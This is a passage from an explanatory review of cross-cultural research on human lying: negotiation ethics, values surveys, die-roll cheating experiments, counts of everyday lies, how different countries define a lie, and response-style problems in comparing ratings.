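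That is evidence against the claim only if sellers see a buyer from their own country as an insider, and a Chinese seller may see an unknown buyer from the next city as a stranger. Rivers (2009), in an earlier article also called *Negotiating with the Chinese*, found that Chinese negotiators rated such tactics as significantly less appropriate when they had a relationship with the other party. A personal relationship may matter more than a shared nationality. The survey covered only Chinese negotiators, so it can't show whether relationships matter more in China than elsewhere.

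#### Why the two groups moved in opposite directions

Suspicion is one possible reason for the American result. Cramton and Dees (1993), in *Promoting Honesty in Negotiation*, argue that many business people doubt others' ethics and feel justified in behaving less than ideally to protect themselves. They think this defensiveness causes much of the deception in negotiation. An American who expects a Chinese buyer to use tricks might use some first. A Chinese seller who expects an American to be more honest has less reason to do so.

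Chinese participants reported a higher likelihood of using the tactics with an American than Americans did with anyone. A Cambridge Judge Business School (2016) commentary suggests that one could still call the Chinese participants the more honest group in this study, because they behaved better with foreigners and the Americans behaved worse. This is true only of how each group's answers changed when the other negotiator was a foreigner.

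The foreign buyer was also far away, so participants might have expected less future contact or less damage to their reputation at home. This could have contributed to the American result, but it would not explain why the Chinese participants became slightly more scrupulous. A version with a foreign buyer who lives nearby would separate nationality from distance.

### Whether bluffing is lying

Some philosophers and business writers argue that negotiation tactics are not lies. In their view, nobody is deceived, because both sides know that opening offers are inflated and that "this is my final price" may not be final.

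Glac and colleagues review several versions of the argument. In 1968, Carr compared business to a game and regarded bluffing as a skill of good negotiators. Carson argued that bluffing about one's position isn't a form of lying and may be justified. Allhoff rejected the comparison with games but thought that the role of negotiator permits and even requires bluffing, much as other roles carry their own duties. White wrote that misleading an opponent about one's true settling point is "the essence of negotiation".

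Allhoff's argument is about whether bluffing is permissible, and someone could accept it while still calling a bluff a lie. But if Carson's argument is right, bluffs do not belong in research on lying.

Suppose a seller says she can't accept less than $50,000 for a machine when she would take $40,000. If she expects the buyer to take this as a customary opening move, she isn't trying to make the buyer believe it, and by the traditional definition she isn't lying. Her remark would then be like the servant's "Madam is not at home".

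But sellers usually say such things because the buyer might believe them. A claim that no buyer believed would not raise the price. So the seller may be lying even if buyers know that sellers often lie. A poker player who bluffs likewise hopes to be believed by people who know the game. Unlike poker players, who have all agreed to the rules, a first-time buyer may not know what sellers consider fair.

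There is some evidence that people treat bluffing as a special case. Glac and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Anton in which MBA students and clergymen generally found it acceptable to misstate one's bargaining position. A 1998 survey of business students by Lewicki and Robinson had a similar result.

#### Whether the objection explains the differences between countries

The objection is strongest for traditional competitive bargaining, where the comparisons of China with Canada and the United States showed little or no difference. Leaving out those tactics would widen the average gap between the countries. The objection is much weaker for false promises, because people rely on them when they sign contracts and don't treat them as part of the ritual.

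Expectations could still differ between countries. If negotiators in one country routinely assume that the other side's figures are exaggerated, misrepresenting information there might work more like an inflated opening offer elsewhere. The nationality experiment is consistent with this. Americans were more willing to make false promises to a Chinese buyer, perhaps because they expected the buyer to see through the promises. Chinese participants were less willing to make them to an American, perhaps because an American might take them at face value. But suspicion would produce the same results, so we can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right.

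In Liu and colleagues' data, ratings of hard bargaining and false promises had a correlation of 0.25 in Canada and 0.45 in China, which suggests that Canadians separate the two more clearly than Chinese participants do. Canadians who found an extreme opening demand acceptable were only slightly more likely than others to find a false promise acceptable. The higher Chinese correlation could mean that participants there saw the tactics as more alike, or just that some people rated everything high and others rated everything low.

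Researchers could test the objection by asking participants whether the other side would believe each statement. If Chinese participants accepted false promises mainly when they thought the buyer would not believe them, the disagreement with Canadians would be partly about what counts as deception. If they accepted false promises even when they thought the buyer would be fooled, the disagreement would be about how bad the deception is.

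### Limits of the SINS questionnaire

An overall SINS score is a poor measure of attitudes to lying because many of the tactics don't require lying. *Ethically questionable negotiation tactics in the Austrian workplace*, a survey of 304 people, found support for a different classification into pretending, deceiving and lying. This classification is better suited to comparing how countries judge lies, because someone can accept pretending to be uninterested and still reject making a false statement.

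The items that describe lies give even less detail than short stories do, so a misrepresentation could be a rounded-up sales figure or a concealed safety fault. The items also describe the other person as an opponent, which may lead some participants to see the deal as more competitive than they would at work.

Respondents to the questionnaire also give a considered opinion about tactics that people may use in the heat of the moment. Kröcher and colleagues point out that researchers have often treated such tactics as deliberate calculation. They gave a revised version of the questionnaire, SINS II, to 495 experienced practitioners, along with a new measure of what drives people to use the tactics. The drivers ranged from calculation to emotional reactions, with norms and social pressure in between.

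A negotiator might consider false promises inappropriate and still make one because the boss expects it or the other side has just made an insulting offer. Negotiators in two countries could therefore hold the same opinion of lying but lie at different rates because their workplaces differ. Kröcher and colleagues describe their measure as exploratory, and it would need testing in several countries before anyone could use it to explain the gap between China and Canada.

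## Whether stated judgments match how much people lie

Like negotiators, other people may tell lies they say they disapprove of, and most of the ratings so far come from small samples of people judging invented stories. Researchers can check these ratings against large surveys of public values, experiments in which people can gain by lying, and surveys in which people count their own lies. Much of this evidence concerns lying for one's own gain, so it is a better check on ratings of self-serving lies than of white lies.

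### Values surveys

The European Values Study is a series of interviews with large national samples. Interviewers read out a list of acts, including "lying in your own interest", and ask how far each can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Storm (2016), in *Morality in Context*, analyzed answers from the four waves between 1981 and 2008, all of which included this item. The 2008 wave covered 67,490 people in 46 countries.

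The World Values Survey, a related project that extends beyond Europe, used the same wording in the early 1990s. IHSN's *Justifiable* (2021), a catalog entry for those data, shows that 51.9% of the 22,125 people who answered chose "never", while the rest considered self-serving lies at least slightly justifiable.

Storm found that people who excused lying in their own interest also tended to excuse taking bribes, dodging fares, cheating on taxes and claiming benefits they had no right to. They apparently took the question about lying to be about cheating rather than polite lies. Storm combined the five items into one score, so it measures more than attitudes to lying. Halman (2013), in *European Values Study*, compared European countries on a similar scale that leaves lying out.

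One national survey that asked about lying by itself is Caucasus Research Resource Centers' *Knowledge of and attitudes toward the EU in Georgia, 2009* (2009), in which 70% of respondents said that lying for your own benefit is never justified, 25% sometimes and 1% always. This doesn't show that Georgians are stricter than the people in the World Values Survey, because they had three options instead of ten. Someone who would choose 2 on the longer scale might well choose "never" on the shorter one.

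Even a reliable ranking of countries would only compare opinions. Sieben and Halman, who studied attitudes to tax cheating, fare dodging and benefit fraud in *Morality and the Public Good in Post-Socialist European States*, warn that such attitudes do not necessarily match behavior. For example, a person may tolerate tax evasion by others but still pay their own taxes in full.

### How a die roll can reveal lying

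Gachter and Schulz (2016) measured lying itself with an experiment. Each participant sat in a cubicle, rolled a die twice in a cup and reported the first roll. Reports of one to five earned that many units of money, and a six earned nothing. Nobody else could see the die, so anyone could claim a five without being caught.

The researchers can't tell whether a particular person lied, but they know what honest reports from a large group should look like. The last column below gives an invented example with 600 people.

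| Number reported | Payment | Expected if all are honest | Invented group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| One | 1 | 100 | 70 |
| Two | 2 | 100 | 90 |
| Three | 3 | 100 | 115 |
| Four | 4 | 100 | 130 |
| Five | 5 | 100 | 145 |
| **Average payment** | | **2.50** | **3.07** |

The invented group reported too few sixes and too many fives. Presumably nobody lies in order to earn nothing, so the 50 people who reported a six probably rolled one. If they are the honest people who happened to roll a six, and honest people roll a six one time in six, there should be about 300 honest people in the group:

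fully honest share = 6 × (50 ÷ 600) = 50%

A similar calculation gives the share who would claim a five whatever they rolled. There are 45 more fives than expected. But one in six of these people will really have rolled a five, so the extra fives come from only five-sixths of them:

share who always claim five = (45 ÷ 600) × 6/5 = 9%

The remaining 41% presumably lied by less, for example by turning a six into a three.

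The second roll gives participants an excuse. Someone who rolls a one and then a four can report the four and feel that it was at least a real roll. If everyone reported the better of their two rolls, the average payment would be 3.47.

### Students in 23 countries

Gachter and Schulz ran the experiment with 2,568 students in 23 countries. The average claim ranged from 2.96 in the most honest national group to 3.96 in the least honest, so every group fell between complete honesty (2.5) and claiming a five every time (5).

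They compared these averages with an index of corruption, tax evasion and political fraud in each country, using data from at least eight years before the experiments. The rank correlation was 0.66, where 1 would mean the countries ranked in the same order on both measures. Students from countries with less rule-breaking than the world average claimed an average of 3.17, compared with 3.53 for students from the other countries.

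Fewer students were fully honest where rule-breaking was common. The share who always claimed a five was not clearly related to the index of rule-breaking. Gachter and Schulz conclude that people judge how much dishonesty they can justify based on how much they see around them.

Students from more collectivist countries also claimed more. This fits the popular view that collectivist societies are more tolerant of lying, at least for lying for money. But the collectivist countries in the sample also had much more rule-breaking (the rank correlation between individualism and the index was -0.79), so it is hard to say whether collectivism or rule-breaking matters.

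The experiment also directly compared what people say with what they do, which is rare. Students rated how justifiable various acts of cheating are, and those with stricter opinions claimed less money. Each extra point of strictness was associated with a claim 0.055 units lower, after adjusting for rule-breaking in the student's country and the student's background.

The experiment is good evidence that stated judgments and lying for money are connected, but poor evidence of how closely. The link looks very weak, and the whole analysis explained only about 2% of the variation in claims, but much of that variation is luck. Even if everyone were honest, claims would range from 0 to 5 depending on the die, and people's opinions about cheating couldn't predict their rolls.

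### Predictions and behavior in five countries

Mann and colleagues describe a different version of the task in *Does Culture Shape Our Underlying Tendencies Toward Dishonesty?* (Behavioral Scientist). They gave it to more than 2,000 people in China, Colombia, Germany, Portugal and the United States. Participants silently chose the top or bottom of a virtual die, saw the result, and then reported which side they had chosen. They earned the equivalent of 10 cents for each dot on the side they reported. If the top showed two, the bottom showed five, so a participant who had chosen the top could earn 30 cents more by lying.

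In this version, participants keep their choice secret instead of the roll. Honest people should report the better side half the time, or 10 times in 20 rolls. Participants reported it 58% of the time, or about 11.6 times. On average, they lied on fewer than two of the roughly ten rolls where lying would have earned them more. Most of the cheating came from many people lying a little.

Mann and colleagues tested students and members of the public separately in each country. The ten samples ranged from 53% to 63%, and the differences between students and the public within a country were larger than the differences between countries. Students cheated more than the public in every country except Portugal. The students were younger, poorer and more educated, but they also did the task in a university laboratory rather than a coffee shop, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

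Separate groups of people in the same countries predicted that participants would report the better side 70% of the time, with large differences between countries. They also thought that people from their own country would be the most dishonest.

These predictions give us reason to be cautious about using beliefs as evidence of how much people lie. Beliefs about which nations are honest were related to how corrupt people thought each country was. But a country's reputation for corruption may come mainly from its officials, and a stranger in a coffee shop may behave quite differently from them.

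#### Whether the two experiments disagree

The results of the five-country and 23-country experiments conflict less than their papers suggest. Mann and colleagues, who ran the first, emphasize how similar the countries were, while Gachter and Schulz, who ran the second, emphasize a difference. On a scale from 0 (complete honesty) to 100 (claiming the most money every time), participants in the five-country experiment scored about 16 overall, and the ten samples ranged from 6 to 26. In the 23-country experiment, students from countries with less rule-breaking scored about 27 and the others about 41. The tasks differ, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but that 14-point gap would be modest in either experiment.

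The 23 national averages varied more widely, from about 18 to 58, and a project with only five countries could easily miss the extremes. The five-country project still had some contrast, because Germany, China and Colombia were in both projects and Germany had far less rule-breaking than the other two.

In a third project, which covered 15 countries, estimates of dishonesty in a coin flip ranged from 3.4% in the United Kingdom to 70% in the least honest country. With 100 participants in a country, chance alone could move its estimate by about 20 points in either direction. An error that size is too small to explain the whole range, but large enough to make the exact ranking unreliable.

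### How often people say they lie

Park, Serota and Levine (2021), in *In search of Korean Outliars*, asked a random sample of adults in South Korea how often they lied. The average was 1.48 lies a day, but the most common answer was zero and the median was one. About 12% of respondents told half of the lies.

For *The Prevalence of Lying in America* (2010), Serota, Levine and Boster asked 1,000 American adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. Sixty percent said none, and 5% told almost half of the lies. Oakland University gives the American average as one or two lies a day, about the same as the Korean figure.

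Koreans and Americans reported similar numbers of lies on average, but a typical Korean admitted to slightly more lying than a typical American. The median was one lie a day in Korea and zero in the American sample, where 60% reported no lies and lying was more concentrated among a few people. Koreans also reported stronger intentions to lie for a friend in trouble, but the extra lie a day was not necessarily of that kind.

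These surveys depend on people remembering their lies, being willing to admit them, and on what they count as a lie. Someone who doesn't regard a denial made out of modesty as a lie will leave it out, as the Chinese adults in the 2001 comparison with Canadians presumably would have.

The totals don't separate white lies from other kinds, but most of the lies may be white lies. In a study that followed 632 people for 91 days, participants told 116,366 lies, about two per person per day, and almost 90% were white lies. If this is true elsewhere, counts of everyday lies are more relevant to the white-lie ratings than any dice game is. But comparing those ratings with behavior would require a count of white lies in each country.

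Research on motives can't fill this gap yet. In *Toward a Pan-cultural Typology of Deception Motives*, the five-country collection of accounts mentioned earlier, Levine and colleagues (2016) had each participant describe only one lie, so the accounts show which motives exist but not how often people act on them. White lies may also be underrepresented, because people are more likely to remember a serious lie, such as hiding an affair, than a minor one, such as a false compliment about a haircut.

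### Why cheating for money is a poor check on white lies

If people in country A rated white lies as more acceptable than people in country B did, and also claimed more money in the die game, that would not show that the ratings were accurate, because falsely claiming a five spares nobody's feelings. Someone could think it kind to praise an ugly scarf and still refuse to take money dishonestly, or could insist on blunt truths among friends and see no harm in taking a few extra coins from a research budget.

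A mismatch wouldn't prove much either. Chinese adults rated white lies more favorably than Canadians did in the three-country survey, but Chinese participants cheated about as much as Americans and Germans in Mann and colleagues' die-rolling experiment. Both findings can be true even if everyone reported their views accurately. The comparison is even less useful for modesty lies, because people who tell them give up credit rather than take money.

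Some evidence suggests that honesty in one area of life is a poor guide to honesty in another. In a survey in the same five countries, people said how likely they were to behave dishonestly in eight areas. The differences between countries depended on the area, and individuals' answers also clustered by area. People were again predicting their own behavior rather than being observed, but the results give little reason to expect that a country's score on a money game will match its ratings of kind lies.

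The die experiments are more relevant to self-serving lies. People everywhere condemn these lies, yet in most samples many people told small ones when it paid. They may hide their real opinions on questionnaires. More likely, people who condemn hiding a theft regard claiming an extra unit or two as too minor to count.

### What a direct test would need

A direct test would have to give people a reason to tell a white lie and give researchers a way to know what those people really thought. For example, participants in two countries could read a mediocre short story, rate it anonymously from 1 to 10, and then meet the author, who would ask for a rating. A participant who privately gave the story a 4 but told the author 7 would have inflated the rating by three points.

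The same people would need to rate how acceptable such a lie is, preferably some weeks earlier so that the ratings didn't influence what they told the author. Researchers could then test whether people who approve of white lies tell bigger ones, and whether people in the country with the more favorable ratings also inflate their feedback more. These are separate questions, because a pattern across countries may not hold among individuals.

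Some participants should give their second rating to someone other than the author. People may be more generous whenever they speak to another person, so only extra generosity towards the author would suggest that they are sparing the author's feelings. Researchers should also vary whether the author asks for frank criticism or seems nervous. Afterwards, they could ask participants whether they expected the author to believe the rating. If participants did not expect this, the rating may have been a polite formula instead of a lie.

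If the correlation between ratings and behavior were 0.2, a study would need about 200 people in each country to have a good chance of detecting it, and many more to show that the correlation was stronger in one country than in the other. A version for modesty lies could arrange for participants to do well on a test, then have a classmate who did badly ask them how it went.

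## Whether people in different countries mean the same thing by a lie

Researchers who ask people to count their lies, or to say whether lying is ever justified, rely on everyone using the word "lie" the same way. Other researchers test this by describing a statement and asking people whether it was a lie, not whether it was acceptable.

People in every country studied agree that ordinary lies are lies, such as when someone who ate a cake denies it. They disagree more about unusual cases, such as an honest mistake or a false excuse that happens to come true. They are also less inclined to call something a lie when they approve of it, which makes their answers harder to interpret.

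### Coleman and Kay's eight stories

Much of this research uses a method from Coleman and Kay (1981), which Adha (2023), in *A Cross-Cultural Investigation of the Conception of Lie*, describes and applies in four more countries. Coleman and Kay proposed that a typical lie has three elements:

- the statement is false
- the speaker believes it is false
- the speaker means to deceive the listener

They thought that a statement with more of the three elements was a clearer case of a lie, but that a lie did not need all three. They wrote eight stories to cover every combination of the elements and gave them to American English speakers at a university in California. They analyzed the answers of 67 people.

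Three of the stories have only one element each. In one, the nurse story, a doctor asks whether a patient is there to have his appendix or his tonsils out. The nurse has just read the charts but mixed them up, so she gives a false answer that she believes is true.

In another, the fan story, a man shows his boss his tickets for a big game, and the boss warns that he will need a better excuse for missing work. On the day of the game he phones in sick. He has only a slight stomachache, but it turns out to be food poisoning. What he said was true, although he didn't believe it.

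Participants said whether each statement was a lie, and how sure they were that most other people would agree. Coleman and Kay combined the two answers into a score from 1 (very sure it was not a lie) to 7 (very sure it was a lie), with 4 for people who couldn't say.

The Americans gave the nurse an average score of 2.97 and the fan 4.61. Across all eight stories, their scores depended most on what the speaker believed, then on whether the speaker intended to deceive, and then on whether the statement was false. This fits the traditional definition in philosophy, which doesn't require a lie to be false.

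An average score near 4 can mean that participants were unsure, or that they were sure but disagreed with one another. The scores also depend on what participants think others would say. In Adha's Chinese sample, all 81 participants called the denial about the cake a lie, but the average was only 6.42 because some doubted that others would agree.

### Indonesians, Chinese, Hungarians and Russians

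Adha adapted the stories for 102 Indonesians, 81 Chinese people, 110 Hungarians and 119 Russians. The table shows their average scores next to the American ones. The three columns after each story show which elements it contains.

| Story | False | Believed false | Meant to deceive | US | Hungary | Russia | Indonesia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denying having eaten a cake | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6.96 | 6.97 | 6.87 | 6.89 | 6.42 |
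| Truthfully naming a culprit | No | No | No | 1.06 | 1.14 | 1.44 | 1.24 | 1.90 |
| Hiding a destination by naming a shop on the way, which has moved | Yes | No | Yes | 3.66 | 2.35 | 3.55 | 5.05 | 5.56 |
| Pretending to be ill to avoid a test, but really being ill | No | Yes | Yes | 5.16 | 5.68 | 5.28 | 3.27 | 5.45 |
| Praising a dull dinner party without expecting belief | Yes | Yes | No | 4.70 | 5.37 | 4.96 | 5.25 | 4.42 |
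| Avoiding a question about an ex-boyfriend by saying he has been ill | No | No | Yes | 3.48 | 3.82 | 3.66 | 3.22 | 3.26 |
| The nurse's mistake | Yes | No | No | 2.97 | 2.47 | 3.48 | 4.59 | 5.44 |
| The fan's excuse | No | Yes | No | 4.61 | 3.45 | 3.28 | 1.63 | 2.57 |

The countries differed most clearly over the nurse and the fan. In China, 73% of participants said the nurse lied and 16% said the fan did. In Indonesia, the figures were 53% and 7%. Many Indonesians pointed out in their comments that the fan really was ill.

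Because the stories cover every combination of elements, the averages also show roughly how much each element matters. The effect of falsity is the average score of the four false statements minus the average of the four true ones. In Indonesia this is 5.45 − 2.34, or about 3.1 points. The next table gives this difference for each element.

| Element | US | Hungary | Russia | Indonesia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
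| Statement is false | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Speaker believes it is false | 2.6 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Speaker means to deceive | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

The intention to deceive matters about equally in all five countries. The Indonesians and Chinese give more weight than the others to whether the statement was false and less to what the speaker believed.

Adha concludes that belief may play no part in the Indonesian and Chinese ideas of a lie, and that philosophers' emphasis on it is ethnocentric. An earlier Japanese study that used the same stories also found that falsity mattered most. But Arabic speakers in Mecca answered much as the Americans did, so the difference isn't simply between Western countries and the rest.

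#### Whether the stories measure what they should

Each combination of elements appears in only one story, so other details can affect the result. The nurse's mistake could lead to the wrong operation, and Adha thinks this harm raised the nurse's score. Adha also suggests that Chinese participants judged the girl severely because she was deceiving her mother when she pretended to be ill.

Participants may not have read the stories as Coleman and Kay intended, either. Some Indonesians commented that the nurse had pretended to know the answer, and one Chinese participant called her answer a guess. These participants seem to have thought she misrepresented how sure she was, so their answers don't show that they ignored her state of mind. The fan's intent is also unclear. Coleman and Kay counted the fan as not meaning to deceive, but a man who phones in sick presumably hopes his boss will believe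 him.

The Chinese sample came from one private college in northwestern China, and 84% of participants were under 20. Adha excluded 39 of the original 120 for misjudging the cake story or the story about truthfully naming a culprit. We think the results are good evidence that people classify unusual cases differently, but weaker evidence that Chinese adults in general disregard what the speaker believes.

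The disagreement about falsity and belief makes little difference for most of the lies in acceptability studies. Someone who praises an ugly scarf, denies a donation or hides a theft says something false, knows it is false, and usually wants to be believed.

### Misleading someone with the truth

By the traditional definition, a true statement is not a lie, even if it misleads. In *Lying Without Saying Something False*, Reins, Wiegmann and colleagues (2021) tested whether Russian and English speakers agree. They analyzed answers from 300 people in the United Kingdom, 136 at a Moscow university, and 97 Russians living mainly in Western countries.

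In one story, Emma buys a house with money she inherited from her mother and then wins the lottery. When an acquaintance asks how she could afford the house, she replies that last year she won the lottery and bought the place. In another version, she says nothing and shows a photograph of herself in front of the house with a giant lottery check. The acquaintance concludes that the winnings paid for the house.

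All three groups mostly agreed that people who misled others in such ways had lied. They were less likely to say so when the false impression came only from the context, as when Emma remarks that winning the lottery lets people buy their dream houses.

The Moscow group gave slightly lower lie ratings than the British, but the difference was clear only for actions such as showing the photograph, where it was about a third of a standard deviation. The Russians abroad did not differ significantly from the British. Most of the Moscow participants were young women studying psychology, so the small difference may not be cultural.

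Reins and colleagues might also have got different ratings with a more casual verb. They used *solgat'*, one of several Russian words for lying, to ask whether the person had lied. Rozina (2018), in *Conceptualization of lying in Russian and English*, finds many more colloquial verbs of lying in Russian than in English, but no Russian counterparts for some English verbs about lying for profit.

Thalmann and colleagues (2021) also found similar answers in China and Germany. Most participants in both countries said that a person lies by using a word like "some" to suggest "not all" when the truth is "all", but most did not count evasive answers or misleading actions as lies. Chinese and European participants therefore seem to agree more about misleading truths than about honest mistakes.

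### Nunch'i and unstated meaning in Korea

*Nunch'i* is a Korean form of indirect communication in which speakers hint at what they mean and listeners work it out. For example, a guest might say it is getting late and expect the host to understand that she wants to leave. If both people know what a vague answer means, it may not deceive anyone.

Kim tested this by asking Koreans and Americans to rate how deceptive messages were. Some were honest, for comparison, and the rest were untruthful, incomplete, irrelevant or unclear. The listener could work out the meaning of some of these through *nunch'i*, while in others the speaker was covertly misleading.

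Kim predicted that Koreans would not consider the *nunch'i* messages deceptive if they were understandable and suited the situation. Kim also predicted that both groups would see the covert messages as deceptive, but that their ratings would differ by type of message.

The results only partly supported the predictions. Koreans rated *nunch'i* messages that said too little or were unclear as significantly more deceptive than Americans did. Cultural differences in indirectness generally did not explain the ratings.

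Perhaps people who are used to listening for unstated meaning notice more quickly when someone is holding something back. The written messages could also have been poor examples of *nunch'i*, which may depend on tone and on how well people know each other.

In the Hong Kong study by Yeung, Levine and Nishiyama, students did not consider it deceptive to leave things out or be vague, although Americans in similar studies did. The Korean and Hong Kong results point in opposite directions, so they don't support the generalization that East Asians have a narrower idea of deception than Americans.

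### When people approve of a lie

In the seven-country project, Cantarero and Szarota asked students to rate how much of a lie each of the 27 acts was, from 0% to 100%. The average rating was 77%, although the researchers had written every story to describe a lie. The six lowest-rated acts were all for someone else's benefit, and the seven highest-rated were all selfish. Three of the helpful acts averaged below 50% in at least two countries.

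Students who judged the acts morally better were less likely to call them lies. This link was significant in every country and ranged from -0.27 in Mexico to -0.43 in Poland and the Netherlands. A helpful intention seemed to matter mainly because it made the act look morally better. Once the researchers controlled for moral judgment, helpful intention no longer predicted how far students considered the acts lies.

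Their Polish experiment found a similar effect with matched stories. Participants rated how much each act was a lie on a scale from 1 to 7, and selfish acts averaged 6.00 and helpful ones 5.35.

People's judgment of an act may affect whether they call it a lie, and calling it a lie may affect how they judge it. Cantarero and Szarota cite a study by Cheung and colleagues in which children judged polite and altruistic acts more harshly when the researchers called them lies, though the label made no difference to how they judged selfish acts. Cantarero and Szarota acknowledge that their studies can't show whether people first judge an act and then decide what to call it.

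#### Moral judgments in disguise

Suppose adults in country A give a false compliment an average "lie" rating of 60% and adults in country B give it 80%. They might have different ideas of what a lie is. Or they might agree that the speaker said something she knew was false and wanted her friend to believe it, but adults in A might be reluctant to use a harsh word for a kind act. Their lower rating would then reflect a moral judgment about the compliment.

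Disapproval can have the same effect. Adha suggests that the Chinese participants who misjudged the truthful statement about the culprit may have disliked it as a blunt accusation. If so, Adha excluded them for expressing a moral view rather than for misunderstanding the story.

Letting people express their moral view separately can reduce the problem. Reins and colleagues asked how good or bad the behavior was before asking whether it was a lie. The Russians living abroad judged the deceptions less harshly than the British did but were about equally likely to call them lies, so more lenient people don't always avoid calling a deception a lie.

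The dinner-party story also shows that people can call a statement a lie and still find it acceptable. Most Indonesian participants said the guest had lied when he praised the evening, and several commented that this was polite or acceptable. In an American-Chinese comparison by Chen, Hu and He (2013), the Chinese participants were more likely than the Americans to call a statement a lie, but more tolerant of it.

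Researchers can also ask people directly whether the speaker believed what she said and whether she wanted the listener to believe it. If people in two countries agree on these points but disagree about whether she lied, they differ in when they use the word "lie".

### Is a modest denial a lie?

The two comparisons of Chinese and Canadian adults reached different results on whether both groups mean the same thing by a lie. In 2001, Fu and colleagues found that Canadians classed denying a good deed as a lie, but Chinese adults did not. In the survey published in 2022, participants in Canada, Singapore and China classed about 95% of all the statements as the researchers expected.

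Coleman and Kay's elements don't explain the 2001 result. Denying a good deed has all three elements, as does denying having eaten the cake, which Adha's Chinese participants clearly considered a lie. Chinese and Canadian children in a 2001 study also agreed that modest denials were lies.

Widespread disagreement about whether modest denials are lies seems unlikely. The researchers left out wrongly classed statements, yet their analysis of modesty lies had about 65 more participants than their analysis of immodest truths. The 95% figure alone doesn't rule out such disagreement, because only two of the 12 statements each person classed were modest denials. A third of the participants were in China, so their answers about modest denials made up only about one in 18 of the total.

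Chinese people may have changed how they use the word for "lie", but the older Chinese participants in the three-country survey were already middle-aged in 2001, so they would have had to change their usage as adults.

The type of story may have contributed. The adults in 2001 judged children, and a pupil who modestly says "not me" to a teacher may seem well-mannered. Cantarero and Szarota suggest that in Poland, where complaining is normal, people might not consider it a lie to answer "so-so" when they feel great. Chinese adults could have seen the pupil's denial similarly. But approval alone probably wouldn't be enough to stop people from calling the denial a lie. In the Polish experiment, approval lowered the average rating by less than a point, and participants still tended to call the helpful acts lies.

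The wording of the question seems a more likely explanation. In the three-country survey, participants had to call each statement a truth or a lie. Someone who saw a modest denial as mere politeness had no way to say so, and was unlikely to call it the truth. Participants then classified the opposite statement in the same story, which made the contrast obvious.

The wording of the possible answers can greatly affect how many people call a statement a lie. Turri and Turri (2015) described a man who tries to mislead federal agents about where his friend is, but unknowingly tells them the truth. When participants could answer that he tried to lie but only thought he had, 10% said that he actually lied. Wiegmann, Samland and Waldmann (2016) objected to the wording of the answers and repeated the experiment with changes. This time 81% said that he lied, or 58% when the researchers emphasized that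 his statement was true.

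## Problems in comparing ratings across countries

Even when people in two countries agree on what counts as a lie, they may not mean the same thing by "somewhat bad". Answering habits, translation and the choice of participants can all create a difference between two national averages, or hide one.

### Response styles

A response style is a habit of answering in a certain way regardless of the question. Some people tend to agree with statements, some prefer the middle of the scale, and others prefer the ends. *Response Styles in Survey Research* lists eight of these styles, which distort the average and spread of answers in different ways.

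Suppose three groups hold the same views about Anna's scarf. Group A uses the scale from -3 to +3 as the researchers intended. Group B rates everything half a point higher. Group C avoids strong answers, so each of its ratings is half of Group A's.

| | White lie | Blunt truth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | -1.0 | +1.0 | 2.0 |
| Group B | -0.5 | +1.5 | 2.0 |
| Group C | -0.5 | +0.5 | 1.0 |

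A researcher who looked only at the white lie would conclude that Groups B and C are half a point more lenient than Group A. That difference is slightly larger than the 0.44 points that separated China from Canada and Singapore on white lies in the three-country survey.

Comparing the gap between the two ratings solves the problem for Group B, because its habit raises both ratings equally. It doesn't help with Group C, whose gap would make them seem to care only half as much about honesty. But all three groups still prefer the truth, so the order of the two ratings is safer evidence than the size of the gap.

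Researchers can go further and standardize the ratings by expressing each one relative to the average and spread of that participant's ratings. This would give the three groups the same overall average and spread, so it would erase a real difference if people in one country condemned everything more strongly. Standardizing also works best when each person rates many varied acts, but participants in the three-country survey gave only 12 ratings each.

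#### Which habits go with which countries

Harzing (2006), in *Response styles in cross-national mail survey research*, found that, across 26 countries, respondents' tendencies to agree with statements and to choose extreme answers both varied with national characteristics, including collectivism and power distance. *Individual and culture level components of survey response styles* reports that extreme answers are most common in cultures that favor self-reliance.

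Researchers explain judgments of lies by cultural traits, such as individualism, that may also affect how people use rating scales. If people in individualist cultures choose more extreme numbers, they will give lower scores than people elsewhere to a lie that everyone considers equally bad. It will then look as if individualism makes people stricter about lying.

In the three-country survey, Canadians rated self-serving lies more harshly than Chinese participants did, and rated telling the truth about a theft or an affair more favorably. Both differences may have arisen simply because Chinese participants chose ratings nearer the middle of the scale.

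The white-lie result is harder to explain by a preference for the middle of the scale, because ratings of white lies were already close to neutral and such a preference would barely move them. A habit of giving everything a higher score doesn't fit either, because Chinese participants rated truths about misdeeds lower than Canadians did.

The tendency to agree is probably a smaller problem. Van de Vijver and van Hemert found preliminary evidence that it has only a small, though systematic, effect on survey answers, and rating something from "very bad" to "very good" doesn't involve agreeing with a statement. Questionnaires about collectivism are more vulnerable to it. In the three-country survey, students scored higher than older adults on both collectivism and individualism. They may have held both sets of values more strongly, or just tended to pick higher numbers.

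The language of a questionnaire also affects ratings. Harzing found that people gave more middle answers in English and more extreme answers in their native language. The Chinese and German participants who judged the filmed conversations in Canada answered in English. This could have helped to hide a Chinese preference for white lies or for blunt truths, though the German preference for blunt truths still showed.

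### Comparing oneself with the neighbors

A man of 5 feet 9 inches will probably feel tall where the average man is 5 feet 8, and a man of 5 feet 11 will feel short where the average is 6 feet. If both rate their height on a scale from "very short" to "very tall", the shorter man may give the higher rating. Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002), in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, call this the reference-group effect. (A Likert scale is a row of graded answers, such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".)

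They suspected that it was distorting research on collectivism. In a review of 76 published comparisons between East Asians and North Americans, they found that only 42 came out in the expected direction, no better than chance. Yet when they asked 14 professors who specialized in Japan about the 23 items of a common questionnaire, the professors' opinion leaned the expected way on every item.

To test their explanation, they gave the questionnaire to 27 Canadians who had taught English in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada. With the standard wording, the answers only weakly supported the expected pattern of more independent Canadians and more group-minded Japanese. The pattern became clear when participants compared themselves with people from the other country. When they compared themselves with people from their own country, the Canadians scored as more group-minded than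 the Japanese.

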